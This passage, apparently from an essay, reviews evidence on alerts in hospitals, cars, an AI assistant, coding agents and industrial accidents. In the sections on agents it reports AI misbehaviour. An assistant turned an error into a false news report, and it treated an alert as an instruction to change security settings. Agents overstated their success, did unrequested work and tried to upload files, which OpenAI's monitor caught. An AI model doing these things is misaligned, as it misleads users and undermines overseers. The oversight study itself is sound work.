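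The additional transfers may be how the system saved lives, if patients reached intensive care while treatment could still help. Rossetti and colleagues report that CONCERN can predict deterioration up to 42 hours earlier than other systems. But the trial compared it with usual care, not with a later warning, so it doesn't show how much the extra hours helped. The preprint reported an 11.2% reduction in length of stay, but *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a corrected figure of 4% (1% to 7%).

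The Taiwanese trial has the simplest design of the three that measured deaths. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI model read each patient's electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and warned the doctor if it predicted a high risk of death. The trial's researchers randomly assigned individual patients and chose deaths as the main outcome in advance. The difference in death rates was 0.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.1 to 1.3 points, so the benefit could be very small.

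Most of the benefit was among patients with high-risk recordings, whose hazard ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.90). Taj and colleagues treat this as a reason for caution, but it is also what we would expect if the warnings worked, because doctors received none about the other patients.

The two smaller trials measured how fast patients received antibiotics. In the American trial, the computer showed doctors a flag and sent a message to a pharmacist. Patients got antibiotics 42 minutes sooner and spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 for the control group. With 598 patients, the trial was too small to show whether the alerts reduced deaths. If 14% of the control group had died, it would have had only about a one-in-six chance of detecting a 19% reduction in deaths.

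In the Thai trial, all emergency staff could see the machine-learning alert on a screen, and the control group had a conventional rule-based alert. The gap of 8.3 percentage points has a 95% interval of about 0.5 to 16 points if patients are treated as independent. The uncertainty is probably greater, because patients on the same shift shared staff. The median time to antibiotics fell by only four minutes, from 50 to 46.

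Yin and colleagues reviewed 28 randomised trials of hospital monitoring and found no clear reduction in deaths for any type of system. The odds ratio for death was 0.91 (interval 0.35 to 2.30) for systems based on fixed rules and 1.22 (0.61 to 2.31) for predictive models. Both intervals include a large benefit and serious harm, so these results are not evidence that alerts fail. The main analysis of deaths covered only 13,716 cases. It left out SCREEN, which counted deaths up to 90 days, and CONCERN, which included intensive-care units.

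### When staff respond promptly

The best-known evidence for a sepsis alert comes from a non-randomised study. TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, uses machine learning to flag possible sepsis and prompts a doctor or nurse to confirm each alert. Scientific American reports that about 2,000 health workers used it at five sites affiliated with Johns Hopkins Medicine. The system monitored 590,736 patients, and Adams and colleagues (2022) analysed 6,877 who had sepsis and were flagged before they received antibiotics.

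Patients were less likely to die if staff confirmed the alert within three hours. The adjusted difference was 3.3 percentage points (1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7%. Al-Juhani, Desoky and colleagues (2025) add in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* that patients received antibiotics about 1.8 hours sooner when staff dealt with the alerts promptly.

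All the patients had an alert, and the comparison is between those whose alerts staff confirmed promptly and those whose alerts they did not. Staff probably respond faster when the diagnosis is clear or the ward is quiet, and either could improve a patient's chances even if the faster response made no difference. This could skew the comparison. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 patients have clear symptoms and 1,000 have confusing ones, and that 10% of the clear cases and 20% of the confusing ones die however fast staff respond. Staff promptly confirm 75% of the clear cases but only 45% of the confusing ones.

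| | Clear cases | Confusing cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt confirmation | 750 | 450 | 165 of 1,200 (13.8%) |
| Late or no confirmation | 250 | 550 | 135 of 800 (16.9%) |

Prompt confirmation appears to cut deaths by 3.1 percentage points, or 18.5%, but this difference could appear even if prompt confirmation had no effect. Adams and colleagues adjusted for the differences they could measure, but patient records don't capture everything that makes a case confusing or a shift busy. The study could also underestimate the benefit if staff respond fastest to the patients who look most ill. Taj and colleagues rate the risk of bias as serious.

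A trial avoids this problem by comparing all patients assigned to the alert, including those whose alerts nobody answered, with all patients assigned to the control group. Staff can still bias the comparison. In CoMET, a trial that Yin and colleagues reviewed, clinicians tended to move patients who seemed sicker into the beds with the new risk display, so the groups were no longer alike.

The same caution applies to COMPOSER, a sepsis alert for nurses in two American emergency departments. The death rate among 6,217 patients was 1.9 percentage points (0.3 to 3.5) lower than forecast from the period before the alert. Patients received antibiotics sooner only when the nurse acknowledged the alert and intended to notify a doctor immediately. The alert may work only when nurses pass it on, or nurses may pass on alerts for patients who would have been treated quickly anyway.

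### The kidney alerts

Alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, have had worse results. A program can detect the condition from a rise in creatinine, a waste product in the blood. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, which reports a randomised trial, cites ten earlier non-randomised studies, seven of which found better patient outcomes. Three earlier randomised trials were less favourable, and some of their results suggested harm.

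Wilson and colleagues ran the first of these trials at the University of Pennsylvania and published it in 2015. The system paged the doctor and pharmacist of each of 1,201 patients, while another 1,192 patients received usual care. *A narrative review of the impact of interventions in acute kidney injury* reports odds ratios of 1.16 for death (0.81 to 1.68) and 1.25 for dialysis (0.90 to 1.74), so neither difference was clear. The alerts did not change how doctors treated the patients, which is enough to explain why they did not help.

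In 2021, Wilson and colleagues published a larger trial in six American hospitals. The alerts brought no overall benefit, and in the non-teaching hospitals more patients died with the alerts than with usual care. Chance may explain some of this, because comparing subgroups of hospitals sometimes shows differences that aren't real. But harm is possible, since a kidney alert can prompt doctors to do more without making the patient better. In *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024) reviewed 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found no reduction in deaths, but more dialysis and more consultations with kidney specialists. However, the injury was less likely to get worse with alerts, and patients took fewer anti-inflammatory painkillers, which can harm the kidneys.

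Another explanation is that doctors learned of the problem from the alert but didn't get enough help to treat it. *Impact of an Electronic Alert in Combination with a Care Bundle* argues that alerts work better alongside staff training and a set list of treatment steps. But its evidence comes from comparing patients before and after the change, so it may overstate the alert's benefit, as the sepsis studies did.

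The alert may also come too late for some patients. *For Whom the Bell Tolls* describes a further analysis of the first trial, which suggested that patients whose injury develops slowly might benefit most. Clinicians would have more time left to act when the alert arrived.

### What separates alerts that helped from those that did not

The algorithm's accuracy does not explain the pattern. SCREEN's alert checked for just three signs, yet it may have saved lives. *Predicting Patient Deterioration* summarises a 2013 trial by Bailey and colleagues in which alerts for 19,116 patients were highly specific for later deaths and transfers to intensive care, but sending the alerts to a nurse manager changed neither outcome.

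A better explanation is that someone was clearly responsible for the next step. The successful message went to a pharmacist, who could help get the antibiotics to the patient.

Escobar and colleagues (2020) studied a programme in 19 American hospitals that also made specific people responsible. Nurses working remotely reviewed hourly risk scores and contacted a rapid response team when they were concerned. Deaths within 30 days of an alert were 16% lower (10% to 22%) than in hospitals that had not yet started the programme. The hospitals did not start in random order, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap in deaths.

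Sepsis alerts also have an advantage because sepsis has a standard treatment that works better when it starts early. Doctors who receive a kidney alert often have to find the cause before they know what to change. Even a useful diagnosis may not save lives during a trial. In a second Taiwanese trial that Taj and colleagues describe, an alert helped doctors find more patients with weak hearts, but deaths within 30 days hardly differed (4.3% with the alert and 4.5% without).

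These explanations come from comparing different alerts in different hospitals. The pharmacist trial, for example, had no group that received the flag alone, so we don't know how much the message added. Yin and colleagues found no randomised trial that directly compared the main types of monitoring system, and they recommend that future trials make this comparison while keeping the clinical response the same.

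An alert also has to give staff information they don't already have. CONCERN showed doctors signs of nurses' worry that were otherwise scattered through the nurses' notes, and the Taiwanese warning used patterns in the heart trace that a doctor might not see. The Thai alert could add less because the emergency department already had a rule-based alert, and half of the control patients received antibiotics within 50 minutes.

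## Records from systems in service

The hospital trials show little about what nurses did in the minutes after an alarm. Records from ordinary work can supply some of that information, but how the cases got into the record matters a great deal.

### Bedside alarms

Christopher Bonafide and colleagues at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia filmed 100 children and 38 nurses on one ward in 2014 and 2015, and matched the video to the times of the alarms. According to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*, the 551 hours of video contained 11,745 alarms, of which 50, or one in 235, needed action. The median response time was 10.4 minutes when nurses were outside the room and 1.2 minutes for alarms about lethal heart rhythms.

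One explanation for the long delays is *alarm fatigue*, in which people respond slowly or not at all after many alarms that needed no action. In 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, named alarm fatigue the most common factor contributing to serious alarm-related incidents. The other explanation is that nurses leave most alarms alone because they judge, usually correctly, that nothing is wrong. They could hardly respond to every alarm, since the video contains about 21 an hour for each child and a nurse with three such patients would get more than one a minute.

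The best evidence for fatigue comes from a smaller study by the same team, *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015). Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 20 children in intensive care and 20 on a general ward. They timed how long the nurse took to enter the room, or look in, after a potentially critical alarm that sounded when no staff were there. They also counted the non-actionable alarms the child's equipment had produced in the two hours before that alarm.

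| Unit | Non-actionable alarms in previous two hours | Alarms timed | Half answered within | 90% answered within | Time estimated by model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 0–29 | 70 | 1.6 min | 18.6 min | 2.8 min |
| | 30–79 | 122 | 6.3 min | 22.5 min | 5.3 min |
| | 80 or more | 27 | 16.0 min | 32.0 min | 8.5 min |
| General ward | 0–29 | 159 | 9.8 min | 25.0 min | 7.7 min |
| | 30–79 | 211 | 11.6 min | 44.6 min | 11.5 min |
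| | 80 or more | 58 | 8.3 min | 63.8 min | 15.6 min |

In intensive care, every measure of response time rises with the number of earlier alarms. On the ward, the median rises and then falls, and the increase is in the slowest responses. After 80 or more non-actionable alarms, one alarm in ten went unanswered for over an hour. The researchers chose 80 because it was the level reached by the 5% of patients with the most such alarms. They filmed only 20 patients in each unit, so the rows for 80 or more alarms may describe only a few children.

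The study was also too small to adjust for the nurses' workload or how ill the children were. The nurses knew about the cameras, and 4 of the 36 said they had responded faster because of them.

A bigger difficulty is that the researchers counted alarms from the same child. If a toddler keeps kicking off an oxygen sensor and sets off 80 alarms in two hours, the nurse has good reason to expect that the next one will be the sensor again. Responding more slowly to that monitor is sensible, and it doesn't necessarily mean that alarms in general have worn the nurse down. In the larger 2017 study, response time had no clear association with the number of non-actionable alarms a nurse had been exposed to in the previous two hours. This is evidence against short-term fatigue, but it doesn't rule out a slower effect from hearing such alarms for years.

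Other results from 2017 fit both explanations. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* reports that nurses with less than a year's experience responded faster. New nurses have had less time both to become fatigued and to learn which alarms are harmless. Nurses also responded faster when no family member was with the child, which looks like judgement, since a parent can call for help. Response times grew by 15% with each hour of the shift, enough to more than double in six hours. Tiredness or growing familiarity with the patients could explain this.

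Nurses answered the actionable alarms in under a minute on average, which is the strongest evidence that they had good judgement. The hospital concludes that they were highly skilled at predicting which alarms would matter. But only 50 alarms were actionable, so if nurses badly missed one in a hundred, the video would probably not show it.

The definition of "actionable" may also make the nurses' responses look better than they were. In the 2015 study, an alarm counted as actionable if it was correct and led to treatment or a consultation. An alarm for a child short of oxygen could therefore count if a nurse arrived within 30 seconds and repositioned the child, but not if the nurse arrived ten minutes later, after the child had recovered. Reviewers could also count alarms that staff should have acted on but didn't, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

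Nurses have less to work out when an alarm is for a lethal heart rhythm, because the monitor classifies it. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, recorded 396,011 alarms in three Swedish emergency departments. Staff confirmed high-severity alarms after a median of 11 seconds and low-severity ones after 132 seconds. When there were 100 more alarms an hour, staff took about 21 seconds longer to confirm low-severity alarms, but less than one second longer to confirm high-severity ones. Staff can confirm an alarm without examining the patient, so these times are not comparable with those from Philadelphia. The pattern does resemble the one in the laboratory experiment with red and amber lights, in which people mostly neglected the amber ones.

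The records suggest that nurses respond quickly to alarms clearly labelled as dangerous, but fatigue may still delay their response to ambiguous ones. Whether or not it does, hospitals have reason to cut the number of alarms, because sorting them takes attention even when nurses do it well.

Many alarms end before anyone could respond. In a Kenyan newborn unit described in *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026), 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less. If the monitors waited 30 seconds before sounding, staff would hear only the remaining alarms, each 30 seconds late. That delay matters little where staff usually take ten minutes to respond, but it is unacceptable when a patient's heart has stopped.

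To make urgent alarms easier to recognise, Ohio State Wexner Medical Center gave emergencies their own sounds. It also reduced the number of alarms nurses received. By the hospital's own account, responses became 15% to 59% faster, but the figures don't separate the effect of the new sounds from that of having fewer alarms.

### Collision warnings and automatic braking

A collision warning sounds when a car is closing too fast on the vehicle ahead. Unlike a takeover request, it goes to someone who is already driving. With automatic emergency braking, the car also brakes by itself if a crash is imminent. Comparing crash records for the two systems therefore gives some idea of how much more effective an alert is when it no longer depends on a person's response.

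The largest body of data comes from PARTS, a partnership between the US government and carmakers. In *Real-World Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Aukema, Berman and colleagues matched equipment lists for 47 million vehicles with police crash reports from 13 states. Without each vehicle's mileage, they could not calculate crashes per mile, so they compared how often vehicles in each group hit the vehicle ahead with how often they were hit from behind. Drivers can do little to avoid being hit from behind, so those crashes stand in for time spent in traffic.

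Suppose that for every 1,000 times they are hit from behind, cars without the system hit the vehicle in front 1,000 times and cars with it do so 510 times. The estimated reduction in front-end strikes is then 49%. The researchers also adjusted for other influences on crashes.

The table adds three earlier or separate comparisons by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. The car figures come from CollisionWeek's *IIHS Reports Automatic Braking Reduces Rear End Crashes 40* (2016) and IIHS's *Front crash prevention slashes police-reported rear-end crashes*, and the truck figures from Heavy Duty Trucking.

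| Data | Crashes counted | Reduction with warning alone | Reduction with automatic braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARTS, model years 2015–2020 | All front-to-rear | 16% (13–20%) | 49% (48–50%) |
| | With injuries | 19% (13–25%) | 53% (51–54%) |
| IIHS, cars, 2016 | All rear-end | 23% | about 40% |
| | With injuries | 6% (not significant) | 42% |
| IIHS, large trucks, 2017–2019 | Rear-end | 44% | 41% |

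In the PARTS data, 84 of every 100 crashes still happen with a warning alone, and 51 still happen when automatic braking is added. Braking therefore prevents about 39% of the crashes that remain with a warning alone. This resembles the file-deletion example in the first section, where most of the gain came from letting the alert itself pause the agent.

Newer figures for automatic emergency braking are similar. IIHS's *Study shows front crash prevention works for large trucks too* reports that the reduction for cars is half of all rear-end crashes and 56% of those with injuries. A second PARTS study, covering 98 million vehicles up to model year 2023, again found a 49% reduction overall, according to MITRE (2025), the non-profit that runs the analysis. MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025) reports that the reduction rose from 46% in the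 2015–2017 models to 52% in the 2021–2023 models. The share of crashes not prevented therefore fell from 54% to 48%, a drop of about 11%.

Several things could bias these estimates. The PARTS data record whether the manufacturer fitted a system, not whether the driver had it switched on, so the estimates probably understate the effect of a system that is on. IIHS notes that carmakers often sell crash-prevention features in packages, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one feature. People who pay for optional safety equipment may also drive more carefully.

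Other biases would make braking in particular look more effective than it is. If a car brakes hard and another car hits it from behind, the comparison count goes up. If braking turns a serious crash into a scrape that nobody reports to the police, the crash counts as prevented when it was only made less severe. These effects would have to be very large to explain the gap between 16% and 49%.

Parasuraman and colleagues correctly predicted in 1997 that most collision warnings would come when no crash was about to happen. Drivers still respond to them often enough that warnings alone prevent about one front-to-rear crash in six.

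In trucks, by contrast, warnings did as well as braking in a study of about 2,000 crashes over two billion miles. The institute compared trucks from the same companies, which removes many differences between drivers. Perhaps professional drivers respond to warnings more reliably, particularly when their employer records video of each incident. A loaded truck also takes so long to stop that braking at the last moment may achieve less. Neither explanation has been tested in these data, and the 3-point difference between the systems could easily be chance.

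### How an error message became news

Failures in AI agents can go unnoticed for weeks. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 such failures in a personal assistant that Wu designed, owns and uses every day. The assistant has run on a single Mac since March 2026. Its roughly 40 scheduled jobs collect material, analyse it with language models and send messages to Wu.

Each of the 22 failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days while every automatic indicator looked healthy. The assistant had 4,286 software tests and 827 further checks, but about 70% of the failures were found because a person read the output and thought something was wrong, for example that a summary looked shallow or that the previous day's analysis had never arrived.

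In one case, the assistant turned an error message into a false news report:

1. Text that the assistant had collected contained a malformed character, which cut short a request to a language model.
2. The program handling the request rejected it with the message "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
3. A logging function printed that message to the channel from which the next program read its results, so the program stored the error as if it were a finding.
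4. A language model then looked for common themes in the findings from about 290 notes. It found error messages among them and wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models.)
5. The assistant sent the analysis to Wu as part of its routine digest.

There was no crisis. Every program had run as coded, and no alarm sounded. Wu calls this kind of failure "fail-plausible". Unlike an ordinary silent failure, which leaves the user without information, it supplied false information in the same form as the true reports around it. The most important repair was one small code change that sent error messages to a separate channel. Wu also told the models not to invent facts, but regards such instructions as the last line of defence.

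Alerts can cause the same trouble. On another occasion, a monitoring program sent Wu an alert, and the assistant saved it in the chat history as an ordinary message. When Wu asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model treated the alert as an instruction. It replied that it was following up the alert and told Wu to change the Mac's security settings.

Several failures lasted because the alarms also failed. During a nine-hour outage, a quiet-hours filter blocked one set of alerts, another program recorded a warning without sending it, and a restart script reported success without checking. Elsewhere, 67 checks had run empty code for months and passed every time. Wu found them only after deliberately breaking something that a new check was supposed to catch and seeing no alarm.

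The 60-day failure was in a backup to an external drive. The Mac's operating system had denied the backup program access to the drive. It had also blocked the tools Wu used to investigate, which returned empty results that looked normal. A backup also gives its owner nothing to read from day to day, so the method that had revealed most of the other failures was little help.

Wu estimates that detecting such failures took 10 to 100 times as long as repairing them. On that estimate, detection would outweigh the other delays in the time condition from the first section, and a faster response from the operator would save very little time. When Wu reviewed the first 15 failures, the checks already in place could have fully caught none of them and given partial warning of two. Checks added afterwards would largely block a repeat of 13. Like the fixed checks in Dubey's tests, these checks depend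 on someone having thought of the failure beforehand.

Wu later added a language model that reviews the previous day's messages. It found real faults, including an invented claim, but it also made mistakes and once reported a complete message as cut short.

Wu presents the 70% figure as a rough share. The list leaves out failures that a test caught before they became silent, and there may have been hundreds of these. It also omits failures that nobody has noticed yet, so the true range of durations probably extends beyond 60 days. And Wu is an unusually attentive user, who sets aside half an hour a week to read the assistant's output.

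Wu wrote the paper with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which also helped build the system and write the incident reports. Wu and Claude classified the failures without independent reviewers, though the reports are public and others can check them. The record shows that an agent can turn its own errors into convincing false reports, but not how common this is in other systems.

### Watching coding agents at work

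Developers who use coding agents have a similar job to Wu's, and most also do it by looking at the result. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. The developers rarely watched an agent in real time, and most never made a point of reading its reasoning. When they did look at it, they usually skimmed.

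Instead, they noticed indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. One developer had noticed that after half an hour or an hour, the agent began doing things nobody had asked for. Another found that redirecting an agent did not get it back on track, so the only remedy was to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

The developers put more effort into the time before and after a run. Beforehand, some listed things the agent must never delete, agreed on a plan with it or divided the work into small pieces. Afterwards, they reviewed the code, often with shortcuts. Many treated passing tests as proof that the code was right, or assumed that the agent had followed its plan. One developer had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit".

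These shortcuts did not work for people in the experiments on supervision. The developers often had little choice but to use them, because agents produce more code than a person can read closely, and each correction requires another review.

Twelve of the 17 people interviewed worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers, and all 17 described their habits from memory. They gave their agents fairly small tasks, which finish quickly, so people have little reason to watch. Agents now take on much longer tasks, so the interviews may be a poor guide to current practice.

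Session logs avoid the problem of memory. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs, containing more than 229,000 user prompts. For Claude Code, the most common agent in the data, they measured how often work stopped or changed direction:

| Event | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| The agent stopped to ask for clarification | 3.0–3.2% |
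| The user interrupted the agent | 4.5% |
| The user objected after the agent had finished | 45.7% |

Users objected about 15 times as often as the agent asked a question, counting as an objection any correction, rejection or report that something didn't work. Asking would not have prevented every objection, because an agent that misunderstands a request may not know that it should ask. But users evidently catch far more problems in finished work than agents raise while doing it.

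Most turns were short, which helps explain why so few people watch. Half lasted 20 seconds or less, and nine in ten ended within a minute and a half. For turns that short, checking the result afterward is reasonable supervision unless the agent does something irreversible. But the longest one in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or more, and someone who checks only at the end of a turn that long may have a lot to undo.

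Users who object often can still miss problems. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the developer kept. Those sessions added 0.47 security flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 in sessions where people wrote all the code themselves. Users objected about equally often in both. An automatic scanner counted the flaws, so some are probably false alarms, and the two groups may have been working on different kinds of software. Still, someone who only checks whether the program works can easily miss a security flaw.

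The agent's own report can also mislead the user. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by Transluce, a research organisation, which found that agents seriously overstated their success in 1.8% of the sessions.

The developers in SWE-chat are early adopters working on public projects, and those who publish their logs may be more careful than most developers. Language models labelled the objections, after the researchers compared the models' labels with those of human experts. The 3% is also lower than the rate of questions Anthropic reported for the same agent, so the rate may depend on who is using the agent and for what.

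OpenAI uses a language model to automatically review the work of its own staff's coding agents. In 2026 the company reported that this monitor, then GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of its most capable models, covered 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. The monitor receives the whole session, including the agent's reasoning and every tool call. It reviews each session within 30 minutes of completion and alerts staff to anything suspicious, so that a person can look at the more serious cases. Among other things, it has caught agents trying to upload files to the public internet.

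According to OpenAI, the monitor flagged every problem that employees had reported independently, as well as problems they had not reported. This is encouraging, but OpenAI is describing its own system, and the comparison is a weak test of how much the monitor misses because employees report only what they happen to notice. A better test would plant known problems in ordinary sessions and count how many the monitor finds, as Wu did on a small scale by breaking things on purpose.

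The monitor's main limitation is that it reviews sessions after they end, so it can't stop an action during the session. The file-deleting agent in the first section would have emptied the store before the review began, and a file uploaded to the internet may have been copied by the time anyone reads the alert. For slower kinds of harm, 30 minutes may be soon enough. Staff can change a leaked password before anyone uses it, for instance, or remove an agent's faulty code before customers receive it.

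## Accident investigations: where the warning failed

Alarm counts and session logs show how people usually respond to alerts, while each accident report describes a single failure. In the five cases below, people had between nine seconds and several hours to respond.

| Failure | Time available | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| North American blackout, 2003 | Nearly two hours | Nobody told the control room that its alarms had stopped |
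| Milford Haven refinery, 1994 | A few hours | A display showed a shut valve as open, and operators then received too many alarms to read |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | 89 minutes before trading opened | Staff did not treat emails about the fault as alerts |
| Air France 447, 2009 | About a minute | The pilots did not act on a correct warning |
| Deletions by coding agents, 2026 | 9 and 103 seconds | The damage was faster than a person could respond |

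### The alarms that stopped

On 14 August 2003, a blackout hit an area of the United States and Canada with about 50 million people. It began in northern Ohio, in the network of a utility called FirstEnergy. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) gives this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm software stalls after its last valid alarm |
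| 14:20 | Remote terminals begin to fail, and the system automatically pages IT staff |
| 14:32 | A neighbouring utility, AEP, calls about a line that briefly disconnected at 14:27, but FirstEnergy has no alarm or record of it |
| 14:41 | The server running the alarms fails, and the system pages IT staff again |
| 14:54 | The backup server fails, causing another page |
| 15:05 | The first of three major power lines touches a tree and disconnects |
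| 15:08 | IT staff restart the main server and believe they have fixed it |
| 15:32 and 15:41 | The second and third lines disconnect |
| 15:42 | A control room operator tells IT staff that the alarms are not working |
| 16:06 | Another major line disconnects, and failures spread across the region |

The server failures triggered alerts, but only the IT staff received them. The investigators found no sign that IT staff told the control room when they started or finished work. After the restart, alarms were not coming through to the operators. IT staff checked that the programs were running but did not ask the operators about the alarms. The software had stalled on one alarm, and the backup server had failed because it took over the software in its stalled state.

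The operators took the absence of alarms to mean that the grid was healthy, and dismissed AEP's call as wrong or irrelevant. Most of the system was still collecting accurate data, so operators who knew the alarms had failed could have searched the screens by hand, though slowly. Several paper charts on the wall were also a visible clue, since their pens drew a flat line at the last valid reading while the paper kept scrolling, but there is no indication that anyone noticed.

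The alarm system could have warned of its own failure, but FirstEnergy had not set it up to do so. One way to detect such a failure is to have a separate program check for a test signal every minute and sound an alarm if none arrives.

Working alarms might not have prevented the blackout. The regional coordinator received alarms about FirstEnergy's equipment but missed them, partly because its staff had to look up which line each alarm referred to. At about 15:33, AEP saw that a line was at risk of overload and asked for reduced power flows, but the line disconnected eight minutes later. Still, FirstEnergy had an hour between the loss of the first line and the final cascade. The Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* reports that investigators concluded the company could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of its system around Cleveland.

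By the time IT staff learned of the alarm problem, 24 minutes remained. They discussed a full restart with the operators, who decided against it because the grid was already precarious and they would have had even less information during the restart.

### Too many alarms to read

At the Milford Haven refinery in Wales, the alarms worked, but there were far too many of them. Direction risques chimiques' *Explosion et incendies Raffinerie Texaco*, a Belgian government summary, describes how a thunderstorm disturbed the whole refinery on 24 July 1994. By late morning, staff had shut down every unit except one, where a low-level alarm led several valves to close. One valve stayed shut after the level recovered, although the control room display showed it as open. Liquid then overfilled several columns and tanks.

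Operators eventually realised that something was wrong and sent the excess to the flare, a system that burns off unwanted gas. Process Engineering's *Luck helped mitigate Texaco fire* reports that the excess was more than the system could handle, and that about 20 tonnes of vapour and liquid escaped when a corroded pipe failed. The accident injured 26 people, and rebuilding cost about £48 million. It could have been much worse if it had not happened on a Sunday, when few people were at work.

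In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators received 275 alarms, or about one every two seconds. If each alarm took five seconds to read, one person would have needed 23 minutes to read them all. Engineers call this an *alarm flood*. A single fault can cause one because it disturbs many connected parts of a plant, each with its own alarms. For example, a blocked outlet raises the level in one tank, then raises the pressure in the next and reduces the flow to a pump further on. Most of the resulting alarms give the operator no additional useful information, though all of them may be accurate.

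Computerised control rooms made alarm floods more likely because an engineer could add an alarm by typing in a limit. On the old panels, each new alarm had needed a light, wiring and some of the limited space.

HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's workplace safety regulator, says that excessive alarms made the operators' response less effective. It also criticises screens that gave no overview of the process, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. The flood of alarms probably mattered less than its fame suggests, because the false valve reading had misled the operators long before the last 11 minutes before the explosion, and fewer alarms would not have corrected it. Comparing the liquid entering and leaving each vessel could have revealed the shut valve without relying on its position signal.

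The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) recommends limiting alarms to the number an operator can effectively monitor. It also recommends promptly starting to remove liquid from the flare system's collection drum when the level in the drum becomes critically high.

An industry guide called EEMUA 191, first published in 1999, turned the idea of a manageable number into figures for each operator:

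| Situation | Alarms | Assessment in EEMUA 191 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation, long-term average | More than 1 a minute | Very likely unacceptable |
| | 1 every 2 minutes | Probably too demanding |
| | 1 every 5 minutes | Manageable |
| | Fewer than 1 every 10 minutes | Very likely acceptable |
| First 10 minutes after a major disturbance | More than 100 | Excessive; operators will probably stop using the alarms |
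| | 20 to 100 | Hard to cope with |
| | Fewer than 10 | Should be manageable |

The international standard IEC 62682 (2014) uses similar figures. It treats about one alarm every ten minutes as very likely acceptable and two as roughly the most an operator can manage over long periods. It defines a flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes and suggests keeping floods to less than 1% of the time. The alarm rate at Milford Haven was about 25 times the flood threshold.

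Alarm floods need a separate limit because the average alarm rate can stay low even when one occurs. A control room that received 275 alarms in 11 minutes and no others for two days would still average fewer than one alarm every ten minutes.

The student experiment described earlier gives the flood threshold some support, since performance held up at 10 alarms in ten minutes and fell at 20. But meeting a target for the number of alarms does not ensure that the right ones remain. An engineer can meet it by removing duplicates, or by raising individual alarm thresholds until the system misses real faults.

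### Ninety-seven emails

Knight Capital was an American brokerage that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US markets regulator (the SEC), explains how the company lost more than $460 million after a faulty software update.

One of Knight's programs split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. In late July 2012, a technician copied new code for this program to seven of its eight servers. The eighth still had an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. In 2005, Knight had also moved the counter used to stop Power Peg when an order was complete. A customer's order with this setting could therefore make the eighth server send smaller orders endlessly.

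The problem appeared on 1 August in orders for trading before the market opened. From 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30 or used them afterwards to diagnose the fault.

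Over the next 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion in shares it had not meant to buy and had sold $3.15 billion in shares it did not own. The eventual loss averaged about $10 million per minute of trading. Senior staff saw a large position building up in one account as soon as the market opened. The account had a limit of $2 million, which the positions would have passed in about a second if they grew at a steady rate. The monitoring screen neither showed the limit nor raised an alarm when Knight exceeded it.

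The staff then made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This activated Power Peg on those servers too, while the program was still trading. The SEC criticised Knight for giving its technical staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Disconnecting it first would have stopped the losses, so a wrong diagnosis would have cost much less.

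The SEC's order does not say how many similar emails staff received on a normal morning, so the warning may have been less obvious then than it looks now. "Power Peg disabled" would also mean little to someone who did not know the history of the code. The SEC argues that Knight could have prevented the losses by including these emails in its monitoring or by having a second technician check the update. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

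### A warning that stopped during the stall

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 carrying 228 people from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, stalled over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009. An aircraft stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which its wings meet the air, is too steep for them to produce enough lift. To recover, the pilot has to lower the nose.

The timings below come from BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigators.

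| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects, probably because ice crystals have blocked the speed sensors. The copilot at the controls raises the nose, and the stall warning sounds briefly twice |
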